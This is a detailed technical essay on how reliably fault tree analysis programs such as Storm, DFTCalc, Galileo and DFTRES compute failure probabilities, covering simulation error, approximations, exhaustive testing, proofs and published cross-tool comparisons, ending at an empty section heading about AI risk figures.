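A valid 95% interval misses the true value one time in twenty, so a correct simulator run on all 369 of Katoen's benchmarks would be expected to produce about 18 intervals that miss. An isolated miss is therefore no reason to suspect the rules or the code, and repeating the run with a new random seed is an easy way to check.

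### Importance sampling and splitting

Importance sampling, the method DFTRES uses, needs far fewer runs. If a simulator raises a failure probability from 0.000001 to 0.5, it counts each failure as 0.000002, which keeps the average correct. The 10% half-width then takes 384 runs instead of 384 million. Real systems don't allow such a perfect adjustment, but *Adaptive importance sampling based on fault tree analysis* (2022) still obtained shorter intervals from 1,000 runs than plain simulation did from 10 million in all but one of 50 cases. In the remaining case, the interval was much wider.

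The method can mislead if the adjusted rates steer the simulator away from an important route to failure. The results for the routes it does take then vary little, so the interval is narrow but in the wrong place. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) warns of very poor estimates when the weights vary widely or the adjusted runs produce no failures. On a model of three queues in the 2023 competition, DFTRES returned 0.94 × 10^(−8) ± 0.3 × 10^(−8) after one minute and 1.3 × 10^(−8) ± 0.5 × 10^(−8) after thirty, both far below the true probability of 9.0 × 10^(−8).

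Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that DFTRES's techniques work best when a few unlikely steps lead to failure. This is often true of fault trees, but not of queues, which overflow through many ordinary steps. On the competition's HECS tree, with a true unreliability of 0.00022 at time 1, DFTRES had the narrowest interval of four simulators after thirty minutes, at ±0.0000001. The simulator FIG, which used plain simulation there, narrowed its interval from ±0.00003 after one minute to ±0.000005 after thirty. That is a factor of six, close to the 5.5 expected if the interval shrinks with the square root of the running time. At that rate, FIG would have needed 2,500 times as long, or 52 days, to match DFTRES.

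Importance splitting leaves the failure rates unchanged and copies promising runs. *Analysis of non-Markovian repairable fault trees through rare event simulation* (Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a coin that lands heads with probability 1/80. The rare event is at least three heads in eight flips, which has a probability of about 0.0001. When a run gets its first head, the simulator continues it as seven separate copies, and each copy that gets a second head becomes five. A copy that reaches three heads counts as 1/35 of a success. The method also works when failure times aren't exponential, which importance sampling generally can't handle. However, it depends on a good measure of how promising a run is. FIG and modes used it on the three queues, and after thirty minutes both had intervals that contained the true value.

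### Time steps and cut sets

Another approximation, which has no error tolerance to adjust, is common in methods that translate the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and their conditional probabilities. These methods can divide the mission into time steps and record only the step in which each component fails. Components that fail in the same step then appear to fail simultaneously, even if one failed first.

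For the plain PAND over A and B from the first section, with rates of 0.1 and 0.5, the true unreliability at time 1 is 0.0175. With ten time steps, the result is 0.0156 if the gate rejects ties and 0.0194 if it accepts them, an error of about 11% either way. With 100 steps, the error falls to about 1%. Coarse time steps can therefore make inclusive and exclusive gates give different results for a tree in which no two components fail at the same moment.

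The other approximation is common in programs for static trees. These programs list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of components whose failure brings down the system, and add up their probabilities. The sum counts a history twice if two cut sets both fail in it. The memory part of HECS-1-1 has ten cut sets, one for each choice of three modules out of five. At 1,000 hours, the sum is 0.00197, which is 9% above the true value of 0.00181. At 10,000 hours, it is 0.92, while the true value is 0.41. The approximation is good only while failures are rare. Programs can avoid the error by subtracting the overlaps or using a binary decision diagram.

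### The tolerance test

A gap caused by numerical or sampling error should shrink when an engineer reruns both programs with a tighter tolerance or with 100 times as many runs. If both programs have guaranteed absolute error bounds, the engineer may not need to rerun them, because two correct results can't differ by more than the sum of their bounds.

Tightening the tolerance is a useful test only if the tolerance is well below the value itself. A program that stops uniformization after one tick returns 0 for the buses at absolute tolerances of 0.0001 and 0.00001. The result looks stable only because both tolerances are too loose. Under the absolute stopping rule, the result for the machine that may break down or retire is also the same at both tolerances, 0.0000001. With a relative tolerance, tightening from 10^(−6) to 10^(−7) and then 10^(−8) changes the result from 0.083 to 0.333 and then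 0.476, which shows that it hasn't settled.

Importance sampling can also make the test misleading. On the three queues, DFTRES's estimate changed by less than half of its original value with thirty times as much computing, while the true value was ten times as high. An engineer who saw only DFTRES and FIG would find a stable gap and might attribute it to the rules. Adding a run with plain simulation or importance splitting is safer, if the failure isn't too rare for the method chosen. The engineer has to shorten the steps for methods that use time steps, and switch to an exact method for sums over cut sets.

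Katoen's two-component tree is an easy case. DFTCalc gives 0.0175 and Storm gives 0.3935 because they propagate failures differently. The table shows the 95% intervals that plain simulation would typically give under each tool's propagation rules.

| Runs | DFTCalc's rules | Storm's rules |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0175 ± 0.026 | 0.3935 ± 0.096 |
| 10,000 | 0.0175 ± 0.0026 | 0.3935 ± 0.0096 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0175 ± 0.00026 | 0.3935 ± 0.00096 |

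The intervals are already far apart after 100 runs. After a million runs, they are 100 times narrower, but the two estimates still differ by 0.376.

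## Software faults and the limits of agreement

A gap that stays the same at every tolerance may come from different rules or from a bug. Bugs in fault tree programs are hard to notice because the program still returns a plausible probability. *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing* (Coppit, Yang and colleagues, 2005) describes the most thorough published search for such bugs in a single program, Galileo. NASA was already using Galileo on a limited scale, including for the International Space Station.

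### Solving every small tree

A hand-written test suite has a few hundred cases at most, and the people who write it tend to test for the faults they already suspect. Coppit and colleagues instead tried to run every valid tree up to a certain size, on the assumption that almost any bug will affect some small input. When two programs disagree on a small tree, an expert can work out the correct answer by hand.

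The researchers compared Galileo with Nova, a reference solver. Nova's code closely follows a formal specification of dynamic fault trees that they had written earlier in the mathematical notation Z, and it has almost none of the optimisations that make Galileo fast and complicated. Galileo has a dynamic solver, which builds Markov chains, and a static solver, which uses binary decision diagrams and accepts only trees without dynamic gates. The researchers could therefore compare three answers for a static tree and two for a dynamic one.

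At first, the program that generated the trees ran out of memory before it had listed all those with three elements, counting both gates and basic events. The researchers solved this by generating only outlines and having a script fill in the gate types and numbers. The script could choose AND, OR, voting, PAND and spare gates. An earlier conference paper on the same test, by Sullivan, Yang and colleagues (2004), gives the number of trees of each size. Those that the researchers ran were:

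| Gates and basic events | FDEPs and sequence enforcers | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | at most one of each | 312 |
| 4 | at most one of each | 67,405 |
| 5 | none | 186,668 |

These 254,385 trees took about a week. There are 93 million trees with six elements, even without FDEPs and sequence enforcers. Nova needed about two minutes for each, so running them all would have taken 355 years.

The test revealed eight faults in Galileo and six in the material the researchers were using to judge it, three in the specification and three in Nova. A single fault often affected many trees, so the number of disagreements is a poor guide to the number of bugs. After diagnosing a fault, the researchers either fixed it or marked the affected trees so that the next round would skip them. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that a skipped tree could also be affected by a second fault.

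### A bug in Galileo and a bug in Nova

The papers describe one fault of each kind in detail. The Galileo fault involved a spare gate with a primary component and two spares, where the primary's failure also made the second spare fail through an FDEP. When the primary fails, the gate should switch to the first spare and keep working until that fails too. Galileo instead moved straight to a state in which the first spare was working but the gate had failed.

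This made the unreliability too high. Coppit and colleagues don't report by how much, but the error could be large. Suppose all three components fail at a rate of 0.0001 per hour in use and the spares are cold. Over 1,000 hours, the correct unreliability is 1 − 1.1 · e^(−0.1) = 0.0047. If the gate fails as soon as the primary does, the result is 1 − e^(−0.1) = 0.095, about 20 times as high.

Galileo's developers had tested every type of gate and some combinations, but probably nobody had tried this combination of an FDEP and a gate with more than one spare. A user who entered such a tree would have had no reason to doubt the wrong figure of 0.095 without a second calculation.

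The fault in Nova concerned sequence enforcers. If an enforcer allows component 2 to fail only after component 1, the program should discard every state in which component 2 has failed first, but Nova lacked this check. For an AND gate over the two components, with the same failure rates and mission time as before, the correct unreliability is again 0.0047, but a program that ignored the enforcer would return 0.0091. Nova's simple design made it easier to inspect, but the programmers still translated the specification into code by hand and missed this rule.

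### One tree with two answers

The strangest disagreement involved a tree with no dynamic gates at all. With shorter names, it is:

```
toplevel "S";
"S" and "C";
"C" lambda=0.01 cov=0 res=0.5 repl=2 dorm=0.5;
```

Galileo's dynamic solver and Nova gave the same answer, while the static solver gave a different one. The researchers first suspected the static solver, but their experts found that its calculation was correct according to the published accounts of its method. They then suspected that the two Markov solvers shared a bug, but when the experts calculated the Markov answer by hand, it matched the solvers' answer.

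A leading expert took a weekend to find an explanation. The journal article that had shown the two methods to be equivalent required failure probabilities to be "sufficiently small" but did not define how small. Coppit and colleagues concluded that the failure rate of 0.01 violated this condition and that none of the solvers should have returned an answer. They counted the missing condition as a fault in the specification. According to Sullivan and colleagues, Galileo now warns users about high probabilities.

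This explanation is incomplete. Whether a rate of 0.01 is high depends on the mission time, which neither paper gives. More importantly, if two independent components simply fail at this rate, both methods are exact for a mission of any length. A binary decision diagram multiplies the two failure probabilities, which gives (1 − e^(−0.01t))². A Markov chain that passes through two failures, at rates of 0.02 and 0.01, gives 1 − 2e^(−0.01t) + e^(−0.02t), which is the same expression multiplied out.

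The components in this tree don't simply fail, however. Their coverage is 0, and the restoration factor `res`, which is the share of faults that are harmless glitches, is 0.5. Sullivan and Dugan require the probabilities of all the outcomes to add up to 1, so the other half of the faults bring down the whole system. (The dormancy factor should have no effect, because the tree has no spare gate.)

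The two methods may have disagreed about what happens after a glitch. In a natural Markov model, the component carries on and can have another fault. The two components together have faults at a rate of 0.02, half of which are fatal, so the unreliability is 1 − e^(−0.01t). A static method might instead calculate the probability that a component has had a fault by time t, which is 1 − e^(−0.01t), and count half of it as fatal. This allows each component only one fault, so a component that has had a glitch can never fail. The system then survives only if neither component has had a fatal fault, and its unreliability is

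1 − (1 − 0.5 · (1 − e^(−0.01t)))²

| Mission time | Repeated faults possible | At most one fault per component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00995 | 0.00993 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.093 |
| 100 | 0.632 | 0.532 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.750 |

The two formulas nearly agree when faults are rare and diverge when they are common, which is consistent with the forgotten condition. The forgotten condition would also explain why each solver matched a hand calculation by its own method. This is only a hypothesis, because neither paper mentions glitches as a cause or reports the values the solvers returned, and nobody can rerun the tree without a working copy of Galileo.

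If the hypothesis is right, the condition isn't a basic limit of the static method. Since glitches have no effect, the program can leave them out and give each component a rate of 0.005 for fatal faults only. The probability that both components survive is then e^(−0.005t) · e^(−0.005t) = e^(−0.01t), the same as in the Markov model for any mission time. The two Markov solvers would have been right, at least for components that can have more than one glitch. FFORT's definition of the restoration factor also supports their answer, because it treats a glitch as a failure that is repaired immediately.

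Research on coverage partly supports this. *A combinatorial approach to modeling imperfect coverage* (Doyle, Dugan and Patterson-Hine, 1995) presented a way to calculate the exact unreliability of some systems with imperfect coverage, which researchers had thought required a Markov model. *A separable method for incorporating imperfect fault-coverage into combinatorial models* (Amari, Dugan and Misra, 1999) split the calculation into two factors. The first is the probability that no component has a fault that bypasses the recovery mechanisms. The second is the probability that the system survives the remaining failures, given that no such fault occurs.

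The abstract of Amari and colleagues' paper lists three conditions. The coverage probabilities must be constant and independent of the system's state, the failure rates must be independent of the state, and an uncovered failure must bring down the system immediately. The tree above meets all three, and the abstract does not require small probabilities. With `cov=0`, the second factor is 1, so the result depends only on how the program calculates the first, including how it models a component that has recovered from a glitch.

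A warning about high probabilities is therefore a questionable remedy. It would appear for many trees that both solvers handle exactly, and it would not remove the underlying difference. For a mission of length 10, the formulas in the table already differ by 2.4%, and a user might not consider a 9% failure probability unusually high.

### What the quarter of a million trees left out

Coppit and colleagues had aimed to test trees with up to six elements, because they knew of a tree of that size whose meaning was unclear. It has two spare gates, each with its own primary, and three identical spares entered as one basic event with `repl=3`. Once both primaries have failed, each gate is using one spare. If a spare then fails, the model doesn't show whether the first gate, the second gate or neither was using it. The test stopped at five elements, so it didn't include this tree.

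The limit also excluded ordinary shared spares, which need six elements: a top gate, two spare gates, their two primaries and the shared spare, as in the processor part of HECS-1-1. Smaller trees can contain shared spares in unusual forms, such as when one of the gates has no primary of its own, but the researchers found that their script had wrongly left out trees with shared spares, as well as spare gates with a single input. They describe a better way to divide the work between the generator and the script, but don't report how many of the missing trees Galileo later solved. This omission is significant because Storm's release notes show that shared spares caused wrong results in that program too.

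The script took failure rates and other numbers from a small set of values, so the test did not cover a wide range of rates. Sullivan and colleagues add that they tested how Galileo solves a tree but not how it converts a file's text into a tree. A program could pass every such test and still misread an attribute. The test also excluded systems whose missions have several phases.

The test left Coppit and colleagues less convinced of Galileo's correctness than they had hoped to be, and they warn against drawing statistical conclusions from it. The trees that engineers analyse have more than five elements and different mixtures of gates from the small trees in the test, so the share of small trees solved correctly isn't an estimate of the share for real trees.

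### Why two programs can be wrong together

If two programs return the same number, both may be right, or both may be wrong in the same way. Suppose each gives a wrong answer for 1% of trees. If their errors are independent, both are wrong for only one tree in 10,000, and even then they would usually return different numbers. But if a tenth of each program's errors come from a shared source and produce the same wrong number, both programs return the same wrong number for about one tree in 1,000. Agreement then reduces the chance of an error from 1% to about 0.1%, and a third program with the same shared source hardly reduces it further.

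Reliability engineers know this problem from hardware, where two pumps provide less protection than they seem to if both need the same power supply. Programs can similarly depend on the same specification, team of authors or method.

Galileo and Nova drew partly on the same sources. The researchers wrote the specification that Nova followed partly by studying Galileo's code and talking to the experts behind it. If those experts had misunderstood how a gate should behave, both programs could have contained the same error, and comparing a quarter of a million trees would not have revealed it. The test was much better at finding mistakes that only one program made, such as the missing sequence check.

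Writing a specification can still expose errors, because its writers must settle every case. Coppit and Sullivan (1998) report that specification work with reliability engineers revealed both conceptual and programming errors in an earlier version of the tool. Finding these errors didn't depend on a second program giving a different answer.

Programs with different authors can still share a method, because two companies may well use the same textbook or journal article. According to the help page for *EFcalc*, a calculator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, most fault tree packages use cut sets when one component appears in several places. The usual approximations work poorly when failure probabilities are high. For the memory part of HECS-1-1 at 10,000 hours, two programs that added up the cut set probabilities would agree on a result more than twice the true value.

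EFcalc uses a different method when there are only a few repeated components. It solves the problem once for every combination of those components working or failing, so three repeated components require eight calculations and ten require 1,024. The method becomes slow as the number of repeated components grows, but it avoids the approximation, so comparing a result with EFcalc's could reveal an error that comparing two cut set programs would miss.

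The tree with two answers shows the same benefit. The two Markov solvers agreed, and the researchers noticed the problem only because the static solver used a different algorithm. But they were wrong to assume that the Markov solvers' agreement meant the static solver had a fault. A majority vote would have selected the Markov solvers' answer without revealing that the solvers might be using different models of a glitch. When programs disagree, working through a small example by hand is more informative than counting how many give each answer.

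### Computer-checked proofs

A proof can cover every failure rate and mission time at once, which no set of test cases can do. Researchers at Concordia University have used the proof checker HOL4 to work through much of the mathematics of dynamic fault trees. *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of Dynamic Fault Trees in HOL4* covers AND, OR and PAND gates, FDEPs, and cold, warm and hot spares. It proves formulas for their failure probabilities as well as rules for simplifying trees.

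For a PAND, the main step is to find the probability that one component fails before another. If A and B are independent, the probability that B fails by time t and A fails before it is

∫₀ᵗ f_B(s) · F_A(s) ds

Here F_A(s) is the probability that A has failed by time s, and f_B(s) is the density of B's failure time. With exponential rates of 0.1 and 0.5, this integral gave 0.0175 in the first section. The proved formulas also apply to other continuous distributions, so they can describe components that wear out. As a larger example, the researchers derived a general formula for the failure probability of a cardiac assist system.

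This goes further than *Dynamic Fault Trees Analysis using an Integration of Theorem Proving* (2017), which used HOL4 to check the simplification of the tree and then Storm to calculate the probabilities. That approach removes one source of error, but the final number still depends on Storm's code and applies only to exponential failure times. *Integrating DFT and DRBD Formalizations in HOL4* (2019) links the fault tree proofs to similar proofs for dynamic reliability block diagrams, which describe a system in terms of the parts that keep it working.

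The 2018 work doesn't list voting gates, sequence enforcers or priority-OR gates among the elements it covers. Engineers can write out a voting gate with AND and OR gates, so its absence isn't a serious obstacle. Repairs are harder to add, because the definitions give each component a single failure time.

A proof also depends on its definitions. The PAND is defined as inclusive in the 2018 work, so the theorems about it there don't automatically apply to an exclusive PAND. HOL4 can't be used to determine which kind fits a real system.

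For example, the definition of a cold spare gate says that the gate fails when the spare does, provided that the primary failed strictly earlier. Suppose that the only possible cause of failure is a power surge, which occurs at a rate of 0.0001 per hour and destroys the primary and the spare together. The true unreliability at 1,000 hours is 0.095, but the definition gives 0 because the primary never fails before the spare. The definition of a hot spare gives 0.095, and the one for a warm spare has separate terms for simultaneous failures. The researchers describe a cold spare as a part that can fail only while active, so they probably didn't intend the definition for this case, but HOL4 would still accept a valid proof based on it.

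Finally, these proofs cover formulas, not the programs that engineers run. Kohlen and colleagues published a verified version of interval iteration in 2025, and its proof does cover the code, including rounding, but it starts from a finished Markov model. There appears to be no published proof that a program translates a Galileo file into the right Markov chain. The spare gate bug in Galileo and the missing sequence check in Nova both occurred in that translation step.

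## What published comparisons have measured

Without a proof that the translation step is correct, the best evidence is whether separately written programs give the same number for the same tree. Researchers have compared dynamic fault tree programs on hundreds of trees, but they mostly published running times. Probabilities from two programs appear to have been published for only a handful of trees. The two probabilities agree for every tree except one, which is also the only one whose answer depends on the gate rules.

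### Galileo against CORAL

In 2007, Boudali, Crouzen and Stoelinga compared Galileo with CORAL, the forerunner of DFTCalc. Their comparison deserves the most weight of those published. The two programs came from different universities and used different methods, and the researchers published probabilities as well as model sizes.

One of their trees was the cascaded PAND system. It has three groups, A, C and D, each with four components, and every component has a failure rate of 1. A group fails when all four of its components have failed. An inner PAND gate has inputs C and D, and the top event is a PAND gate with inputs A and the inner gate. Both programs gave an unreliability of 0.00135 at time 1.

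This is easy to check by hand. A group has failed by time 1 with probability (1 − e^(−1))⁴ = 0.1597. The inner gate fails when D does, if C failed earlier, and the top event also needs A to have failed before that. So all three groups must fail and D must be the last, which happens in a third of the cases because the groups are identical:

0.1597³ / 3 = 0.00136

The other tree modeled the cardiac assist system, a device that fails if its processor unit, motor unit or pump unit fails. Both programs gave 0.6579.

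Neither tree tests the gate rules. The groups in the cascaded PAND system share no components, so no two of them can fail at the same time. The cardiac assist system has a functional dependency, but it makes a processor and its only spare fail together, so the spare gate fails under every set of rules. The inputs of its PAND can't fail together, and neither can the two pumps that share a spare. The agreement is good evidence about how the programs build and solve the chain, but it doesn't show that they would agree on a tree that tests the gate rules. The programs were also not entirely independent, since Boudali had earlier published work on fault trees with Dugan, one of Galileo's developers.

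### DFTCalc against CORAL

When Arnold and colleagues presented DFTCalc in 2013, they compared it with CORAL on five trees: two versions of a multiprocessor computing system (MCS), the cardiac assist system, and two versions of a fault-tolerant parallel processor (FTPP). The two programs' results match in every printed digit, although their final Markov chains sometimes differed greatly in size. For the larger FTPP, CORAL's chain had 2,167 states and DFTCalc's had 400, and both programs gave 0.0030616.

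This is strong evidence that DFTCalc shrinks its models without changing the answer, but much weaker evidence about its treatment of gates, because DFTCalc adopted CORAL's method of translating them.

The trees don't reveal differences between gate rules either. In the FTPP, the failure of a network element takes out one processor in each of four groups at once, but each group has its own spare, so the failed processors don't compete for one. In the MCS, a power failure stops several processors, but the shared spare is a memory module, so the processors don't compete for it. Arnold and colleagues also concluded that DFTCalc was faster than Galileo, but they inferred this from the earlier comparison and didn't run Galileo themselves.

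There is a problem with the inputs they printed. They give 0.0460314 for the cardiac assist system at time 10,000, while the 2007 comparison gave 0.6579 for the same system, 14 times as much. Anyone who found these two numbers in the literature might blame the programs. But the system is small enough to solve by hand. With the failure rates that Arnold and colleagues list, the probabilities of survival are:

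| Part | Survives 1,000 hours | Survives 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Processor unit | 0.959061 | 0.586435 |
| Motor unit | 0.995276 | 0.733926 |
| Pump unit | 0.999411 | 0.794841 |
| Whole system | 0.953969 | 0.342100 |

The unreliability is therefore 0.0460 at 1,000 hours and 0.6579 at 10,000 hours. Both published numbers are correct, but the mission time printed in 2013 is ten times too long.

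The same calculation reveals a second, smaller discrepancy. Arnold and colleagues' data table gives the spare pump a dormancy factor of 0.1, but the file shown in their picture of the web tool gives it a factor of 0. The published 0.0460314 matches the file. An engineer who entered the table's values would get 0.0461 at 1,000 hours. This 0.06% difference comes from the inputs, so changing the tolerance would not remove it, although it is small enough to be mistaken for numerical error.

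The MCS results have a similar problem. For the version with two computing modules, the printed rates and mission time give an unreliability of about 0.058, but the published value is 0.998963. Two changes reproduce all six digits: a mission time of 100,000 hours, and a failure rate for the backup disks of 0.00008 per hour, the same as the main disks, instead of the 0.00000008 in the table. The same changes reproduce the published value for the version with four modules. CORAL and DFTCalc presumably received the same files, so their agreement stands. But anyone who wants to test a third program with the printed inputs must first work out what those files contained.

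### The published pairs

The table lists these pairs and the one from Katoen's lecture, with the mission times corrected where the hand calculation shows a misprint.

| Tree | Mission time | Programs | Published unreliability | Cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascaded PAND system | 1 | Galileo and CORAL | 0.00135 from both | no gap |
| Cardiac assist system | 10,000 hours | Galileo and CORAL | 0.6579 from both | no gap |
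| Cardiac assist system | 1,000 hours (printed as 10,000) | CORAL and DFTCalc | 0.0460314 from both | no gap |
| MCS, two modules | 100,000 hours (printed as 10,000) | CORAL and DFTCalc | 0.998963 from both | no gap |
| MCS, four modules | 100,000 hours (printed as 10,000) | CORAL and DFTCalc | 0.997927 from both | no gap |
| FTPP-4 | 1 | CORAL and DFTCalc | 0.0192186 from both | no gap |
| FTPP-5 | 1 | CORAL and DFTCalc | 0.0030616 from both | no gap |
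| PAND over "A or B" and B | 1 | DFTCalc and Storm | 0.0175 and 0.3935 | gate rules |

Researchers chose the trees in the first seven rows to show that a new program worked, and Katoen chose the last to show that rules differ. Because no one drew these trees at random from the ones engineers use, the seven agreements out of eight don't mean that programs agree about 88% of the time.

### Three programs on static trees

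The largest study with a reported comparison of results, not only run times, used trees without dynamic gates. Basgöze and colleagues ran Storm 1.6.3 and two programs for static trees, SCRAM 0.16.2 and XFTA 2.0.1, on 215 trees. They computed the minimal cut sets, the unreliability at time 1 and at 10,000 times between 0 and 10, and a measure of how much each component matters. They checked that all three programs gave the same results, but they don't specify how close two numbers had to be to count as the same.

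This is reassuring about AND, OR and voting gates. The programs come from different developers, and the comparison needed at least two file formats because Storm reads Galileo files while SCRAM uses Open-PSA, so a mistake in reading the trees had a fair chance of showing up. But a script supplied with SCRAM generated 161 of the trees at random, leaving only 54 from other sources. The researchers also left out three trees with negation gates, which Storm doesn't support, and couldn't compare results when a program exceeded five minutes or 30 GB of memory.

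### Comparisons of running times

For dynamic trees, the larger studies concentrate on speed:

| Study | Programs | Trees | Measures | Error bound | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volk and colleagues, 2016 | Storm (prototype) and DFTCalc | 164 | reliability at time 100, mean time to failure | not stated | time, memory, number of states |
| Budde and colleagues, 2020 | DFTRES | 4, with repairs | unreliability at seven times from 0.001 to 1, unavailability | 5% relative for unreliability | time, plots of the estimates |
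| Basgöze and colleagues, 2022 | three configurations of Storm 1.6.3 | 124 | unreliability at the longest time listed in FFORT, or at time 100 | not stated | time |
| Katoen, 2023 | Storm, DFTCalc (2013) and DFTRES (2020) | 369 benchmarks | unreliability, mean time to failure | 0.0001 | time |

The 2016 comparison by Volk and colleagues is the most frustrating, because they must have had answers from both Storm and DFTCalc but don't report whether those answers matched. Within an hour and 8 GB of memory per tree, Storm computed the reliability of all 164 trees and DFTCalc computed it for 145, which gives 145 pairs to compare. For mean time to failure, Storm solved 157 trees and DFTCalc 140, which gives at least 133 more pairs. They do report that Storm needed about 29 seconds in total for the reliabilities, while DFTCalc needed about 26 hours for the 145 it solved.

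In *Fast Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis by Model Checking Techniques*, Volk, Junges and Katoen (2018) again reported a gain of more than a factor of 100. They gained much more speed by adding the method described earlier, which explores only part of the chain. This method returns safe bounds (*The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, 2020), so its results would be easy to compare with another program's. If an exact answer for the same measure lies outside the bounds, rounding is the only numerical error in Storm's approximation that could explain the difference.

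In the largest comparison, Katoen found that Storm solves more benchmarks in one second than the other two programs do in an hour. Katoen doesn't report how many trees all three programs solved or whether any of their results differed. It is also unclear whether the 369 benchmarks are separate trees or whether a tree with two measures counts twice. For an engineer who wants to know how often the programs disagree, a list of their results would be more useful than the timing data.

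It is unclear whether the error bound is absolute or relative, and this affects the speed comparison too. For a tree with an unreliability of 0.1, an absolute bound means a 95% interval of ±0.0001, which takes a plain simulator about 35 million runs. A relative bound means ±0.00001, which takes about 3.5 billion. Importance sampling can reduce these numbers, but Budde and colleagues note that DFTRES doesn't use it for mean time to failure. DFTRES may therefore look slow in this comparison mainly because Katoen required a precision that simulators need a very large number of runs to reach.

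Budde and colleagues' own experiments instead cover failures too rare for plain simulation to be practical. They estimated probabilities down to around 10^(−30) for repairable versions of trees such as HECS and the FTPP, and didn't run a second program on these trees. Their results show that DFTRES's intervals narrow as expected with more computing time, but an interval can narrow around the wrong value, as the queue model discussed earlier illustrates.

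The 2022 study of dynamic trees uses three configurations of the same tool, Storm. The first translates the whole tree into a Markov chain, the second splits the tree only directly below the top event, and the third splits it anywhere and solves the static remainder with a binary decision diagram. Comparing their results could reveal a mistake in the splitting, but might miss one in the translation of the dynamic parts, because all three use the same code for it.

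Basgöze and colleagues used version 1.6.3, the last one before the fix for a bug involving shared spare gates. It isn't clear which trees the bug affected, but a comparison of running times couldn't have revealed it.

Researchers sometimes publish probabilities from two calculations but use the same program for both. *Dynamic Fault Trees Analysis using an Integration of Theorem Proving and Model Checking* lists Storm's results for five benchmarks before and after an algebraic simplification, so the comparison tests the simplification rather than Storm.

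The same paper describes a Storm option called `firstdep`, which removes the open choices that dependencies create, so Storm can build an ordinary Markov chain. The option reduces the computation needed, but it could also reduce a range to a single value, for example in the race between the alarm and the fan. Comparisons of Storm with other programs should therefore record whether this option was on.

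### Data that could provide the missing count

Volk's doctoral thesis at RWTH Aachen University, *Dynamic Fault Trees: Semantics, Analysis and Applications*, includes an evaluation chapter. Volk's *Artefact for PhD thesis "Dynamic Fault Trees"* (2023), a 233.5 MB archive, contains the example files, tools and log files for that chapter. If the logs record the computed values as well as the times, an analyst could compare the values tree by tree without running the tools. Even if they don't, the archive identifies the files and program versions used, which the printed inputs for the MCS do not.

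The results stored in *FFORT* offer another easy comparison, as long as the analyst knows which program produced them. If DFTCalc produced them, checking DFTRES against them is a poor test of the gate rules, because both programs use DFTCalc's translation.

The more recent *Modular criticality analysis for dynamic fault trees* also concerns computing resources, testing whether analysing independent subtrees separately keeps the number of states manageable. A comparison between Storm and SAFEST, which share code, would mostly test SAFEST's new interface and any code its developers have added. Including a commercial program with its own solver would be more informative. Arnold and colleagues mention one, Windchill, as supporting dynamic fault trees, but none of the comparisons described here includes it.

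### Trees that drop out

A comparison of results can include only trees that both programs accept and finish analyzing. These tend to be small trees with common features, on which the programs are least likely to disagree.

*Fault Trees on a Diet*, a project at RWTH Aachen University, ran DFTCalc on 183 trees with limits of two hours and 8 GB. DFTCalc solved 125 of them, including all 12 from the cardiac assist system and a chemical plant, but only 15 of 36 from a railway crossing and 3 of 8 from the Dutch railway company Movares. A comparison based on the original files would therefore have left out most of the railway trees, including some of those closest to engineering practice.

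When the researchers simplified the trees first, DFTCalc solved 174. Volk and colleagues therefore used simplified trees in 2016, which was fair to DFTCalc in a test of speed. But simplifying the trees makes a test of results less thorough. One of the simplification rules, for example, replaces an FDEP below an AND gate with ordinary gates. The top event's probability stays the same, but the programs no longer have to process the dependency, so a mistake in how one of them handles it would go unnoticed.

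Volk and colleagues excluded some trees before running any program. They required every component that depends on a trigger to be a basic event, and they didn't allow spare gates to share a primary or to have overlapping subsystems as spares. They set these limits to avoid trees with undefined behaviour, which is sensible when measuring speed. But an engineer can still draw such a tree, and programs may reject it, interpret it differently or return a number without a warning.

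### Scaled copies

The collections are also less varied than their size suggests. Of the 183 trees in *Fault Trees on a Diet*, 163 are versions of four systems: HECS, the MCS, a railway crossing and a sensor network with filters. These versions differ in, for example, the number of computers or barriers, so most of them add little to a test of the gates.

Storm and DFTCalc both solved 145 trees in 2016, but those trees came from only six systems. If all 145 pairs of results had agreed and the trees were a random sample, an engineer could be 95% confident that the programs disagree on fewer than 2.1% of all trees. But if the programs always agree on either every version of a system or none, there are only six independent observations, and the limit rises to 39%. The correct limit is probably between these figures, because adding a component sometimes creates a new interaction, but it is likely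 to be closer to 39%.

Basgöze and colleagues' 124 dynamic trees have a similar problem. The researchers made 40 of them by replacing one basic event in a static tree with the same small FTPP tree, so all 40 contain the same three dynamic gates. Another 68 came from FFORT, and at least one of these has no dynamic gates.

*FFORT* describes its collection as "large and representative", and the collection does draw on a wider range of industries than the older sets. But a collection that represents published fault trees may not represent the trees on which programs differ.

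The HECS-1-1 calculation showed that errors in the dynamic gates can have little effect on the total, and a short mission makes them even harder to detect. At 100 hours, the unreliability is about 0.0000008 for the processor part and 0.0109 for the whole system, so a program could omit the processors and still return a total within 0.0001 of the correct value. The proportions may differ in the larger HECS trees, but the 2016 comparison also used time 100.

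### How many trees could reveal a difference in the rules

The gate rules give different answers only for certain structures, mainly a PAND with inputs that can fail at the same moment, a race for a spare that affects the top event, and a spare gate inside another gate's spare. Apparently no one has published a count of how many trees in FFORT or the older collections contain these structures.

Judging by the descriptions in *Fault Trees on a Diet*, roughly 122 of the 164 trees in the 2016 comparison contain no structure on which the rules would give different results. These trees belong to three families. In HECS, dependencies disable memory modules and power supplies, but it is the processors that compete for a spare. In the MCS, dependencies disable processors, but the shared spare is a memory module. The railway crossing has a PAND that fails if a switch breaks before a motor, but the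 two break independently, and the tree's dependency affects only the sensors. Even a perfect match between Storm and DFTCalc on all 122 trees would therefore not rule out the 22-fold difference on Katoen's two-component tree.

Larger industrial models may be better tests. Katoen describes a 200-element dynamic fault tree of the emergency power supply in EDF's nuclear benchmark. It has 5 PANDs, 8 spare gates, 2 sequence enforcers and 40 dependencies, and Storm solved it in 14 seconds. With so many dependencies, one trigger quite possibly reaches two inputs of the same PAND or the primaries of two gates that share a spare. Whether one does depends on how the elements are connected, which the counts don't show.

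These structures should be easy to count. A script could search each Galileo file for PANDs whose inputs share a component or a trigger, spare gates that share a spare and whose primaries depend on the same trigger, and spares that contain spare gates. It wouldn't have to solve the trees, so it could include those too large for the programs to solve. Some matches would be harmless, but the search would identify the trees for which two programs' numbers are most worth comparing.

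## Checking an AI risk figure that comes from a fault tree tool

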